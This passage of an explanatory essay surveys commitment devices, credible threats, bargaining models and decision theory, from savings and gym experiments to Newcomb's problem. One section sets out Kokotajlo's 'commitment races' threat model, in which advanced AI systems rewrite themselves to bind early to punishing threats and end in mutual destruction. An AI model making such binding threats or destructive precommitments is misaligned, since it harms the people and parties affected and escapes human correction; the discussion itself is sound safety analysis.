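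Because the account offered only a restriction, opening one is fairly good evidence of wanting to be restricted. The survey gives some further support. In hypothetical choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones, some women were more patient about the distant future than about the present, and these women were more likely to open the account. One would expect this of people who foresee that they will change their minds.

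Declining the account shows much less. A client may have felt no temptation to spend, trusted her own resolve, or failed to foresee the problem. She may also have foreseen it and still preferred not to be bound. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compare two people whose choices fit almost the same standard discounting curve. In six days, each will choose between $100 that day and $150 the next. Their model predicts that both will take the $100 when the day comes, but only one will want to bind himself beforehand. The difference comes from small departures from the standard curve at long delays.

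Studies of this kind often find low take-up. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a contract under which they would deposit money and lose it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About one in nine signed.

People who want to be bound may choose a device that is too weak. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied low-income savers in the Philippines who agreed to pay regular instalments and set their own penalty for defaulting. Bank savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of those who took the contract defaulted, and John concluded that a majority appeared to have chosen a contract that harmed them. One explanation is that they knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it. Choosing a contract is therefore evidence that someone wanted to be bound when she signed, but not that she will keep to it.

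### Binding and resisting side by side

Crockett and her colleagues compared binding with resisting in the same people. The participants were heterosexual men, and the rewards were erotic pictures. Each man rated 400 pictures beforehand, so that the experimenters could offer him a choice between one he mildly liked at once and one he liked more after a wait of roughly four, seven or ten seconds. Every trial lasted 19 seconds whatever he chose, so he couldn't finish sooner by being impatient. He did 42 trials of each of four tasks:

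| Task | What he decided at the start | Could he take the lesser picture during the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Willpower | nothing | yes |
| Choice | whether to take the lesser picture or wait | no |
| Precommitment | whether to remove the lesser picture | only if he had kept it available |
| Opt-Out | whether to take the lesser picture or wait | yes |

A man who chose to wait in the Opt-Out task was much like someone who had made a resolution. Many of the men went back on their choice, more often when the wait was longer. In a behavioural study of 58 men and a brain-scanning study of 20, the men got the better picture more often in the Precommitment task than in the Opt-Out or Willpower tasks. So for these men, being able to remove the temptation worked better than deciding to resist it.

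Crockett and her colleagues also report that men with weaker willpower gained more from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 in the two studies. Part of this correlation may be an artefact. They measured weak willpower by how often a man gave in during the Willpower task, and his gain by comparing the Precommitment task with the average of the other three, including the Willpower task. A man who did badly in the Willpower task by chance would therefore score higher on both.

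In the scans, resisting during a wait engaged several areas that earlier research had linked to impulse control, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The lateral frontopolar cortex, near the front of the brain, was more active when the men chose to remove the lesser picture than when they made a non-binding choice to wait. Its activity did not detectably increase while they were resisting. This suggests that binding oneself and resisting involve partly different processes, at least over a few seconds. But these results are averages over 20 men, and they don't provide a way to classify one person's refusal from a scan.

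Removing the lesser picture carried no penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much participants wanted it gone. The problem is clearer in the waiting task of a later study, *Conquering the inner couch potato* (2018), where participants bound themselves in 49% of the trials that allowed it. Yet in the standard trials, where they could abandon the larger reward while waiting for it, they did so only 1.7% of the time, and 76% of participants never did. They may have bound themselves to avoid the effort of resisting, as Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts, or they may have pressed the button because it was there and had no penalty.

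Being able to commit also raised the estimated chance of getting the larger reward from 71% to 77%. Preventing people from giving up halfway could explain less than a third of that gain. The rest presumably came from people who would otherwise have taken the smaller reward at the start.

### Paying to be bound, or to stay free

Charging people to bind themselves should discourage those who do it only because it is free. Marco Casari used this idea in *Pre-Commitment and Flexibility in a Time Decision Experiment* (2009) to separate two explanations of why people change their minds as a reward comes closer. If the cause is temptation, people who foresee it should pay to fix their choice early, whereas people who are waiting to learn more should pay to keep their options open.

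Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, applied Casari's logic in an online field experiment with 357 people in the United States. Participants could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they kept these private. They could choose at once, or wait a week for more details about the website and then choose. One group could choose at either time without charge. In a second group, waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1, and in a third, choosing at once reduced it by $1.

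| Group | Privacy, chosen at once | Disclosure, chosen at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 30 | 63 | 26 |
| Waiting costs $1 (118) | 24 | 77 | 17 |
| Choosing at once costs $1 (120) | 12 | 35 | 73 |

Cofone counts the 12 people (10%) in the last group who chose privacy at once as paying for precommitment, and the 17 (14.4%) in the second group who waited as paying for flexibility. He acknowledges that these numbers are small and relies more on the finding that the share who waited rose from 22% to 61% when choosing at once cost a dollar. He concludes that people valued flexibility more than precommitment.

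This is hard to accept because 35 people in the last group chose disclosure at once. They took $6 when they could have waited and had the same deal for $7, with the voucher arriving on the same day. They can't have been guarding against the temptation to disclose, since they disclosed. Perhaps they wanted to be finished with the survey, or didn't trust themselves to answer an email. Some of the 12 who chose privacy may have had the same motive. We would also expect the jump in waiting if people didn't care when they chose and wanted an extra dollar. Even the later choice usually came some days before the vouchers arrived, so there was little immediate temptation to guard against.

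Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger used work instead of money in *Working over Time* (2015). Students at Berkeley divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. They did this once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived, and the second time they tended to put off more of the work. They could later choose to make their advance division more likely to be the one that counted. Of the 80 students, 59% wanted this when it was free, but few would pay even 25 cents for it. Students who had put off more work were more likely to want it, which is evidence that at least some of the demand was genuine. Their unwillingness to pay isn't strong evidence against this, because the choice would have moved only a few tasks from one week to another.

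### Whether taking a contract shows a wish to be bound

If a free device is worth nothing to people and each of them misjudges its value slightly, about half will think it worth having. So take-up of 59% could be mostly mistakes. Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues tested this possibility with 1,248 gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). In one of the choices, a member could have $80 for certain, or $80 only if she went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. The condition gains her no money, so if she chooses it, economists would usually infer that she wants to push herself to go.

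Carrera and her colleagues also offered contracts that paid only if members went less often. Suppose a member has a 70% chance, by her own estimate, of going on at least 12 days, whatever she signs. The contract for more visits then costs her $24 on average, and the contract for fewer than 12 costs her $56. She might accept the first to motivate herself to go, but few gym members need help going less often. Yet about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. Carrera and her colleagues attribute this to noise in how people valued the contracts. Some members may also have assumed that a contract offered by researchers must be good for them.

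The researchers found little connection between taking a contract and their measures of how far members' plans and actions diverged. When they gave some members information meant to make them more aware of this problem, demand for the contracts fell, although we might expect people who see their weakness more clearly to want more help. But the information could also have helped members judge whether these particular contracts would work for them. Someone who learns that she will probably miss the target even with $80 at stake has good reason to turn the contract down, as many of John's savers should have done.

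The study leaves open the possibility that some people want to be bound. The contracts for more visits increased attendance, and about half of those who took one turned down the opposite contract. Other experiments have found the link with self-control that was missing at the gym. The women in the Philippines whose answers suggested that they would change their minds were more likely to lock up their savings, and the students who put off more work were more likely to want their first plan enforced. Still, Carrera's result is a strong reason not to infer much from a person's acceptance of a single contract. Offering the opposite contract as well is an easy check, because someone who accepts only the one that fits her stated aim gives better evidence that she wants to be held to it.

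In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2025), Laura Derksen, Jason Kerwin and colleagues found something similar to the savings result. They offered HIV tests to men at high risk in Malawi. Some could make an appointment, with no fine for missing it, and some could stake money they would lose if they didn't get tested. Appointments more than doubled the rate of testing, mostly among men who had shown a demand for commitment, while many of those who staked money lost it. The appointments worked well for these men with almost no outside force behind them, and an observer who counted only financial penalties would have missed them.

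### Resolutions that cost nothing to keep

All of these tests may fail to detect a resolution. If the bar doesn't tempt the office worker, he goes home and won't pay anything to have the bar removed. He may never have liked the bar, he may have resolved so firmly to go home that his friends' calls no longer tempt him, or he may never think of the bar at all. Kurth-Nelson and Redish count a promise to oneself that one is unwilling to break as an internal form of precommitment. By Elster's test it is a resolution, and because it leaves the set of options unchanged, a choice between sets can't reveal it.

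One could instead offer the office worker money to let someone close the bar to him. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that an old friend is in town for one night, which would make the bar worth 12 instead of 2, and that he would hear of it in time. If he would change his plans for that, and the bar doesn't otherwise tempt him, keeping it open is worth $0.1 \times (12-6) = 0.6$ to him, and he should refuse any smaller payment. A man who would go home whatever he heard should accept any payment, however small, since he gives up nothing he would ever use. So the payment a person demands to make a refusal permanent can indicate whether he would reconsider it if he had a reason to. It can't show whether he should, and a man who won't think about the bar may also refuse to think about the offer.

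Temptation can also hide this price. Let the bar have a pull of $p$ on ordinary evenings, when he resists it and goes home. Keeping it open is then worth

$$0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times (6 - p) = 6.6 - 0.9p$$

and closing it is worth 6. At $p = 2/3$ the two are equal, so he would neither pay to have the bar closed nor ask for anything in return. He would look just like someone with no interest in the matter, although he is tempted by the bar and would go there for a good reason.

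The driver in Chicken might pay to be bound even though nothing tempts her. If the other driver would otherwise go straight and force her to swerve, throwing out her steering wheel where he can see it could raise her payoff from -1 to +1, so it would be worth up to 2 to her. She wouldn't pay to throw it out where he can't see, because he would still go straight and she could no longer avoid the crash. The office worker gains just as much from a locked bar if nobody else knows about it. An experimenter could therefore separate the two motives by offering the same device in public and in private.

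## Judging whether others can rely on the refusal

A commitment meant to influence someone else has to be irrevocable, and the other side has to see it. Both conditions are harder to meet than Schelling's house buyer example suggests.

The seller can look for the third party who took the buyer's $5,000 bet and offer, say, $100 to cancel it. The third party gets nothing if the bet keeps the buyer from paying more than $16,000, so they are better off taking the $100. Without the bet, the buyer would again rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Schelling's remedy is for the buyer to bet with so many people that approaching them all would be too expensive for the seller.

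A reputation can replace the bet. If a union leader tells his members that he will get them $2 an hour and that only an incompetent would settle for less, he may lose his job by accepting $1.60. This works only if the members learn both what he demanded and what he got, so the employer may try to keep the talks secret. The pledge must also be precise, because once a threat has failed, both sides would rather avoid the damage and will look for a reading on which the threat doesn't apply. Schelling therefore advises leaving as little room as possible for judgement. Deciding in advance what would reopen a resolution may thus weaken it as a threat.

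### Whether the agent would still do it when the moment came

Schelling wrote in 1956 that a threat is ineffective unless the threatener can show he would have an incentive to carry it out afterwards. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten turned this into a formal test, now called subgame perfection. It builds on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A strategy specifies what a player would do in every situation that could arise, including ones that never do. A subgame is what remains of the game from a point where everyone knows what has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame.

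Suppose that in Chicken driver A chooses first and B can respond. B's strategy is to go straight whatever A does, and A's is to swerve. This is a Nash equilibrium, since A would crash by going straight and B already gets the best possible result. But in the subgame where A has gone straight, B would do better to swerve, so the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect. This formalizes A's reason for thinking B's announcement empty. If B first throws out the steering wheel while A watches, B can only go straight in either subgame, so B's refusal to swerve is now part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

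The test also shows how large a penalty has to be. If the house buyer stakes an amount $F$, paying a price $P$ above $16,000 leaves him with

$$20{,}000 - P - F$$

so he would still accept any price below $20{,}000 - F$. With a stake of $2,000, he can announce that he won't go above $16,000, but a seller who asks for $17,900 will get it. He needs to stake at least $4,000 to make the announcement fully credible.

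Subgame perfection is sophisticated choice applied to more than one person, so it shares the disputed premise that each player will do whatever is best for them when the moment comes. The traveller in the desert fails this test even if he is resolute and would pay. Someone with good evidence that he is resolute can therefore rely on him, even though he would gain by not paying. The test also assumes that the players know one another's payoffs. If A suspects that B would enjoy the crash, A may believe an announcement from B that would otherwise not be credible.

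### When the other side may not see the commitment

Suppose B has no wheel and can't swerve, and there is a 50% chance that A sees this. If A sees it, A always swerves. If not, A swerves with probability 0.9. The probability of a crash is then

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.05$$

and B can expect $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-10) = 0.45$. If B had kept the wheel and swerved against an opponent who swerves nine times in ten, B would have expected to lose 0.1. So a commitment that A has only an even chance of seeing can be well worth making. This depends on how cautious A is when A hasn't seen it, as B's expected payoffs show:

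| Chance that A sees the missing wheel | A otherwise swerves 9 times in 10 | A otherwise swerves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.10 | -4.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | -1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against the bolder opponent, B could have limited the expected loss to 0.5 by keeping the wheel and swerving. If B throws the wheel away with only an even chance that A will notice, the expected loss more than triples.

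In these figures A always believes what A sees. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of error in what the second player sees can remove the advantage of moving first. For example, two firms sell the same good at a price of $12 minus $1 for every unit they make between them, and production costs nothing. The leader first chooses to make 4 or 6 units, and the follower then chooses to make 3 or 4. Each cell gives the leader's profit and then the follower's.

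| | Follower makes 3 | Follower makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |
| Leader makes 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |

If the follower can see the leader's choice, it makes 3 after seeing 6 and makes 4 after seeing 4. The leader therefore makes 6 and earns 18 instead of 16. Now suppose the follower sees only a report of that choice, which is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader makes 6, it will dismiss a report of 4 as an error and make 3 anyway. But then the leader can make 4 and earn 20, so the follower can't reasonably be certain that it makes 6. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to make 4, as they would if they chose at the same time. As *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) points out, Bagwell's argument requires every report to be possible whatever the leader chooses. If one report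 could occur only when the leader had made 6, a follower who received it would know that the leader had made 6.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In the example, suppose the leader makes 6 with probability 0.99 and 4 otherwise. A report of 4 is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower is indifferent between making 3 and making 4. If the follower makes 4 about 51% of the time after such a report, and always makes 3 after a report of 6, the leader has no reason to change these probabilities. The leader expects to earn about 17.97, almost the full 18. Because the leader occasionally does make 4, the follower has a reason to take the report seriously. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*,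 found that in almost all two-stage games, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise approximately survives a little noise.

In *The Fragility of Commitment*, John Morgan and Felix Várdy found a related weakness. In many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader, the payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all. This is because a follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, and the leader gains nothing by committing if nobody checks. But they also found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of varying quality, and finds no support for his result among experienced players.

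Bagwell's argument seems strongest when people are so sure of what others will do that they dismiss any evidence to the contrary. In Chicken, B going straight while A swerves is an equilibrium even if they choose at the same time, so noise in what A sees doesn't rule it out. But if A is certain that B always swerves, A might see B's steering wheel fly out of the window and mistake it for a hubcap.

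### Obstinate bargainers and their imitators

Schelling remarks that a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul worked out what happens if rational bargainers can imitate obstinate ones.

Suppose Helen and Tom have inherited $100,000 and each demands $60,000. Each might be obstinate and refuse ever to accept less. Otherwise, they are rational and can give in at any time, taking $40,000 and leaving the other $60,000. Rational bargainers have a reason to hide that they are rational, because in this model a bargainer who reveals it gives in at once or almost at once.

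Each rational heir is therefore waiting for the other to give in. Write $\alpha_i$ for heir $i$'s demand as a share of the estate, $r_i$ for the rate at which $i$ discounts the future, and $\lambda_i$ for the rate at which $i$ gives in. If Helen waits for a short time $dt$, she delays the share $1-\alpha_T$ that she could have had now, which costs her $r_H(1-\alpha_T)\,dt$. But there is a probability $\lambda_T\,dt$ that Tom gives in meanwhile, and she then gets $\alpha_H$ instead of $1-\alpha_T$. She is indifferent between waiting and giving in when

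$$\lambda_T(\alpha_H+\alpha_T-1) = r_H(1-\alpha_T), \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda_T=\frac{r_H(1-\alpha_T)}{\alpha_H+\alpha_T-1}$$

Helen would always wait if Tom gave in at a faster rate, and would give in at once if he gave in more slowly. Either way he would want to change his behaviour, so in equilibrium he gives in at this rate. The same formula with the names exchanged applies to her. If both discount the future at 5% a month, the rate is $0.05 \times 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.1$, or roughly a 10% chance of giving in each month.

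Only rational heirs give in, so the longer Tom holds out, the more likely it is that he is obstinate. If this probability is $z$ at the start and he doesn't give in immediately, it is $z e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ months. Starting from 10%, it reaches 27% after ten months and 74% after twenty. It reaches 100% after 23 months, because a rational Tom would have given in by then. Until then, a rational Tom who is still holding out behaves just as an obstinate one would.

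If both heirs have a 10% chance of being obstinate, neither gains from it. A rational Helen expects a result worth $40,000, the same as she would get by giving in on the first day, because the delay uses up any further gain. If Tom has only a 1% chance of being obstinate, he would need 46 months to convince her that he is, at the same rate of giving in. Abreu and Gul prove that in equilibrium both heirs must become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment, which is possible only if Tom gives in at the very start with probability 0.9. Helen then expects $0.9 \times 60{,}000 + 0.1 \times 40{,}000 = 58{,}000$ dollars. She gains $18,000 from the small chance that she is obstinate, even though in this case she is only pretending.

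She can lose all of that gain by demanding too much. If she demands $80,000 and Tom still demands $60,000, her rate of giving in falls to 0.025 and his to 0.05. Each now takes 92 months to convince the other, Tom no longer has to give in at the start, and her expectation is back to $40,000. When the chance of obstinacy is tiny on both sides and each can choose among many demands to imitate, the delay disappears and the more patient bargainer gets more. For example, an heir who discounts the future at half the other's rate gets two-thirds of the estate.

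Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, introduced obstinate types into laboratory bargaining and found that participants imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts. The model is harder to apply outside the laboratory, because the $18,000 depends on the difference between a 10% and a 1% chance of obstinacy, and few negotiators could estimate either figure.

### When refusing to look makes someone trustworthy

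Helen's refusal influences Tom because he can't tell why she refuses. In other cases, people trust someone because they can see that she isn't weighing her options. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of colleagues asked to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees at once impresses us more than one who first asks how many pages it has.

Their model is a repeated game. Suppose a bookkeeper works for a shop owner, and each year she receives a sealed envelope that states what she could gain by cheating him. She may open it or leave it closed, and then she is honest or cheats. The owner sees both what she did and whether she looked, and he decides whether to keep her. If he does, there is a probability $w$ of another year. The letters below are theirs, and the amounts, in thousands of dollars, are illustrative:

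| | Symbol | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's gain from an honest year | $a$ | 10 |
| Owner's gain from an honest year | $b$ | 10 |
| Bookkeeper's gain from cheating in an ordinary year | $c_l$ | 15 |
| Bookkeeper's gain from cheating in an exceptional year | $c_h$ | 100 |
| Owner's result if she cheats | $d$ | -100 |
| Probability of an ordinary year | $p$ | 0.9 |
| Probability of another year if he keeps her | $w$ | 0.8 |

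Suppose the owner dismisses her if she looks in the envelope. If she stays honest without looking, she expects a total of $a/(1-w) = 50$ over the whole relationship. If she looks, she will lose her job anyway, so she might as well cheat, which is worth $0.9 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 100 = 23.5$ on average. She leaves the envelope closed because 23.5 is less than 50.

If the owner didn't mind her looking and dismissed her only for cheating, she would open it. In an ordinary year she would stay honest, because 15 is less than 50, but in an exceptional year she would take the 100. The owner would then expect $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$ a year and would be better off without her. He can therefore rely on her if she doesn't look, but not if she does, when

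$$p\,c_l + (1-p)\,c_h \;\le\; \frac{a}{1-w} \;<\; c_h$$

The left side is the average temptation, which matters to a bookkeeper who never looks, and the right side is the greatest temptation, which matters to one who does. The owner wouldn't need to care whether she looked if the most she could ever gain by cheating were 40, because she would stay honest either way. He also wouldn't need to care if cheating hurt him so little that he gained on average from employing someone who cheated only in exceptional years.

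Looking does the owner no harm in itself, but Hoffman and his colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that the bookkeeper will look, he does better by paying attention to it. This gives him a reason to dismiss even an honest bookkeeper for a glance. They also show that the equilibrium can be made subgame perfect. The bookkeeper can open the envelope at any time, so by Elster's standard she hasn't precommitted. Yet the owner can rely on her refusal to consider cheating, because she would lose by giving it up.

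Mistrust is also always an equilibrium in this game. If the owner is going to dismiss her whatever she does, she may as well cheat, and if she always cheats, he should dismiss her. Simulations in which strategies spread according to their success ended in mistrust, in cooperation without looking, or in a mixture of cooperators who looked and cooperators who didn't. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) later modeled people who deal with each other only once.

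This works only if nobody can look in secret. If the bookkeeper could steam the envelope open at home, leaving it sealed on her desk would prove nothing. Hoffman and his colleagues think others can often tell when someone has looked, for example from the person's questions or hesitation. They cite an experiment in which people read about someone returning a lost wallet and judged the person more favourably if they hadn't hesitated.

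Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested the idea with real money in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). Participants could help another person at some cost to themselves, and in one experiment they could check the exact cost before deciding. More of them helped without checking if others would learn how they had decided. Observers trusted these people more than those who checked and then helped, and the people who helped without checking were in fact more trustworthy when others relied on them. Refusing to check was therefore still evidence of trustworthiness, even though some people probably did it for show.

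### Taboo trade-offs

Observers may also condemn people merely for considering an exchange. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a child's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he chose to save the child. When he had to choose between two sick children, long deliberation improved their opinion of him. Tetlock calls the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, and the choice between two lives a tragic one.

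Hoffman and colleagues suggest that someone who calculates what a life is worth is more likely to give one up if offered enough for it. A person who wonders how much her child would sell for has revealed something alarming about herself, even if she doesn't sell. They predict taboos against such calculations where the temptation is rare but large and giving in does serious harm, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this.

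The administrator doesn't fit Hoffman and his colleagues' model well, because the bookkeeper ignores a gain to herself, whereas the $1 million belongs to the hospital and might pay for equipment that saves other patients. They themselves say we should want politicians to calculate what we would lose in a war, but not how it would affect their chances of re-election. An administrator who refuses to think about the money may look trustworthy to the child's parents and still make a worse decision for everyone else. Hoffman and his colleagues see a similar problem with laws against taboo trade-offs, such as bans on euthanasia. People who call for a ban gain a reputation for principle, but the ban leaves society as a whole worse off.

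### Refusing to hear the other side

A threat has to reach the person it is meant for, so people can sometimes protect themselves by being impossible to reach. Schelling observes that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the victim's family. Similarly, if two countries send negotiators with authority to discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars, neither country can extract a concession by threatening to raise some other tariff, because the other side's negotiators have no power to respond.

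In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) passes on a secondhand report that patients in mental hospitals seem to develop a "cultivated inability to hear" that makes them harder to discipline with threats. He similarly explains that the secret ballot makes it useless to threaten a voter, because she can't prove how she voted.

As with a show of obstinacy, the timing matters. If a woman leaves town after a blackmailer has committed himself to a threat, he will carry it out even though she never read his letter. For the same reason, he has to know that she is out of reach. If he thinks she is reading her post, he will make the threat, and both of them will lose.

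It also matters whether the blackmailer's target could start listening again. If she cancels her telephone line, he can't reach her for some time. If she just lets the telephone ring, he may keep calling because he expects her to answer eventually. He can then rely on her not to answer only if he thinks she is obstinate, and she may want him to think so.

To show what happens when both sides try this, Schelling imagines a society where anyone who signs an offer with the words "cross my heart" is absolutely bound by it. People there bargain by post. A buyer signs a letter offering $16,000 and no more. Before it arrives, the seller signs one demanding at least $19,000. No sale is then possible, even though both would have gained from one. Someone who can't receive letters has an advantage, because nothing the other side signs can deter him from signing first. But if neither side can receive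 letters, neither can be deterred.

### Committing before learning what the other has done

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo generalizes this danger to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in, and will give in to any credible threat it learns of. It therefore wants to commit before it learns of others' commitments. An agent that can work out in advance what another will do may already be responding to a commitment the other hasn't yet made, so "before" needn't refer to clock time.

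Chicken shows why this leads to a race. Suppose each driver can either throw out the wheel at the start, without knowing what the other is doing, or wait and watch. A driver who waits and sees the other's wheel fly out will swerve. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. Suppose also that if both wait, both swerve. The payoffs are then those of the original game, with throwing out the wheel in place of going straight. When both drivers can commit, neither gains an advantage from it, and the contest happens earlier, when they know less about each other.

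Kokotajlo worries mainly about advanced AI systems that can rewrite their own code. He imagines two of them resolving early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but with slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose two farmers share a well that gives 100 units of water a day, and the smaller farm can use only 50. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, each farm gets 50. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each gets the same fraction of the most it could get, so the larger farm gets 66.7 and the smaller 33.3. If each farmer has pledged to wreck the well rather than accept less than he would get under the rule that favours him, they will wreck it, each believing that he is resisting a bully.

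Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not prevent this, because the pressure to be first pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough, even though they would all be better off if everyone took longer. To the objection that people seldom ruin each other in this way, he answers that they sometimes do, and that an AI system could bind itself far more easily than a person can. He hopes, but doesn't want to count on it, that an agent that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other bad arguments that it would be harmless. He holds these claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

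Schelling thought the danger itself gave some natural protection, because people who realise that the other side may already have committed itself will hesitate to commit themselves. In the example from Chicken, a driver should wait if there is more than a one in ten chance that the other will commit. But this protects only drivers who think the other is likely to commit, and each driver wants to be thought likely to commit.

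Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, has suggested softening the pledge. When the larger farmer demands 66.7, the smaller one could accept with a probability slightly below three in four and otherwise refuse. The larger farmer then expects a little under $0.75 \times 66.7 = 50$, so he gains nothing by demanding more than the smaller farmer thinks fair. If the larger farmer sincerely believes in his own rule and insists on it, they still keep the well almost three times in four. But when the random draw requires a refusal, the smaller farmer has to give up 33.3 units and get nothing. That refusal isn't subgame perfect, so he needs something to hold him to it.

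*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can easily resist this kind of pressure by refusing to simulate the other side, or work out how it will think, until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw. He now claims only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, his method would keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.

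If two sides have already made incompatible commitments, both want a way out, though they will disagree about which one. Schelling recommends looking for an interpretation that lets the other side give way without breaking its word. A neighbour might persuade the larger farmer that his pledge covered only the summer months. But the more carefully the farmer worded the pledge to make it credible, the harder such an interpretation will be to find.

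## Judging commitments that were never made

The smaller farmer at the well needs something to hold him to his refusal. Some decision theorists think a rational agent needs no such help. In their view, it should do whatever it would have bound itself to do, even if it never had the chance to bind itself.

### Choosing an act, a procedure or a policy

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice, prepared the opaque box, and left. The predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would take only that box (one-boxing), and left it empty if the prediction was that she would take both (two-boxing).

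Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they are likely to bring about, so it favours two-boxing. Nothing the woman does now can change what is in the opaque box, and whatever it holds, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that she ask instead what would happen if her decision procedure gave one answer or the other. They compare her and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, and it makes little sense to imagine one of them showing something else while the other stays the same. Likewise, when the woman imagines two-boxing, she should imagine that the predictor foresaw it. One-boxing is then worth

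$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

and two-boxing is worth

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

so under functional decision theory she takes one box.

A correlation between an agent's choice and an outcome isn't enough to make a precommitment worthwhile. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding precommitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one to give up smoking. She would accept the first if it were offered before the predictor makes her prediction, since it would probably win her the million. She would refuse the second, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on what she is going to do. So one can often work out what functional decision theory requires by asking which precommitments would have been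 worth making.

Updateless decision theory is closely related. An updateless agent picks a whole policy, using the probabilities it had before it found out which situation it was in, and then follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their own theory that also chooses policies, though they think choosing policies rather than single actions matters only in some problems with several agents.

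### The hitchhiker and the blackmailer again

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller will pay her $1,000 in the city, and dying in the desert is as bad for him as losing $1 million. If her accuracy is $q$, a policy of paying costs him

$$1{,}000q + 1{,}000{,}000(1-q)$$

on average, and a policy of not paying costs him $1{,}000{,}000q$. At 99% accuracy, the averages are $10,990 and $990,000. Paying is the better policy as long as $q$ is above about 50.03%, so the driver need only be slightly better than a coin toss. Once he is in the city, a causal decision theorist still keeps the money, while a functional decision theorist pays.

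How the driver predicts payment matters. Suppose she rescues anyone with a wedding ring because she has found that married people usually pay. The traveller's policy then has no effect on whether she stops, so even a functional decision theorist would keep the $1,000. William MacAskill makes a similar point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. He thinks this dependence on the predictor's method takes away much of the theory's appeal, since people who favour one-boxing don't usually ask how the predictor works. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that one should two-box against such a predictor and does not treat this as a flaw. A driver who reads faces is harder to classify, because she might be following the traveller's reasoning or might only have noticed that people who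 blink a lot don't pay.

For blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares use a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, doing $1 million of damage to the victim and the same to herself. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. Because the blackmailer would also suffer, she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Let $e$ be the chance that she wrongly expects someone who would refuse to pay. People who would pay always receive the threat and lose $1,000, while people who would refuse lose $1{,}000{,}000e$ on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

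$$e < 0.001$$

With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so a functional decision theorist refuses even with the letter in her hand. (Yudkowsky and Soares also say that she would pay if the rate were 0.011%. That looks like a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

Her refusal therefore has limits. If a blackmailer sends the same threat to everyone in the telephone book without predicting how they will respond, she pays, because refusing doesn't make her any less likely to get the letter. She also pays a blackmailer whose predictions are wrong too often. But having already received the threat doesn't change her decision, although most people would think it the most important fact.

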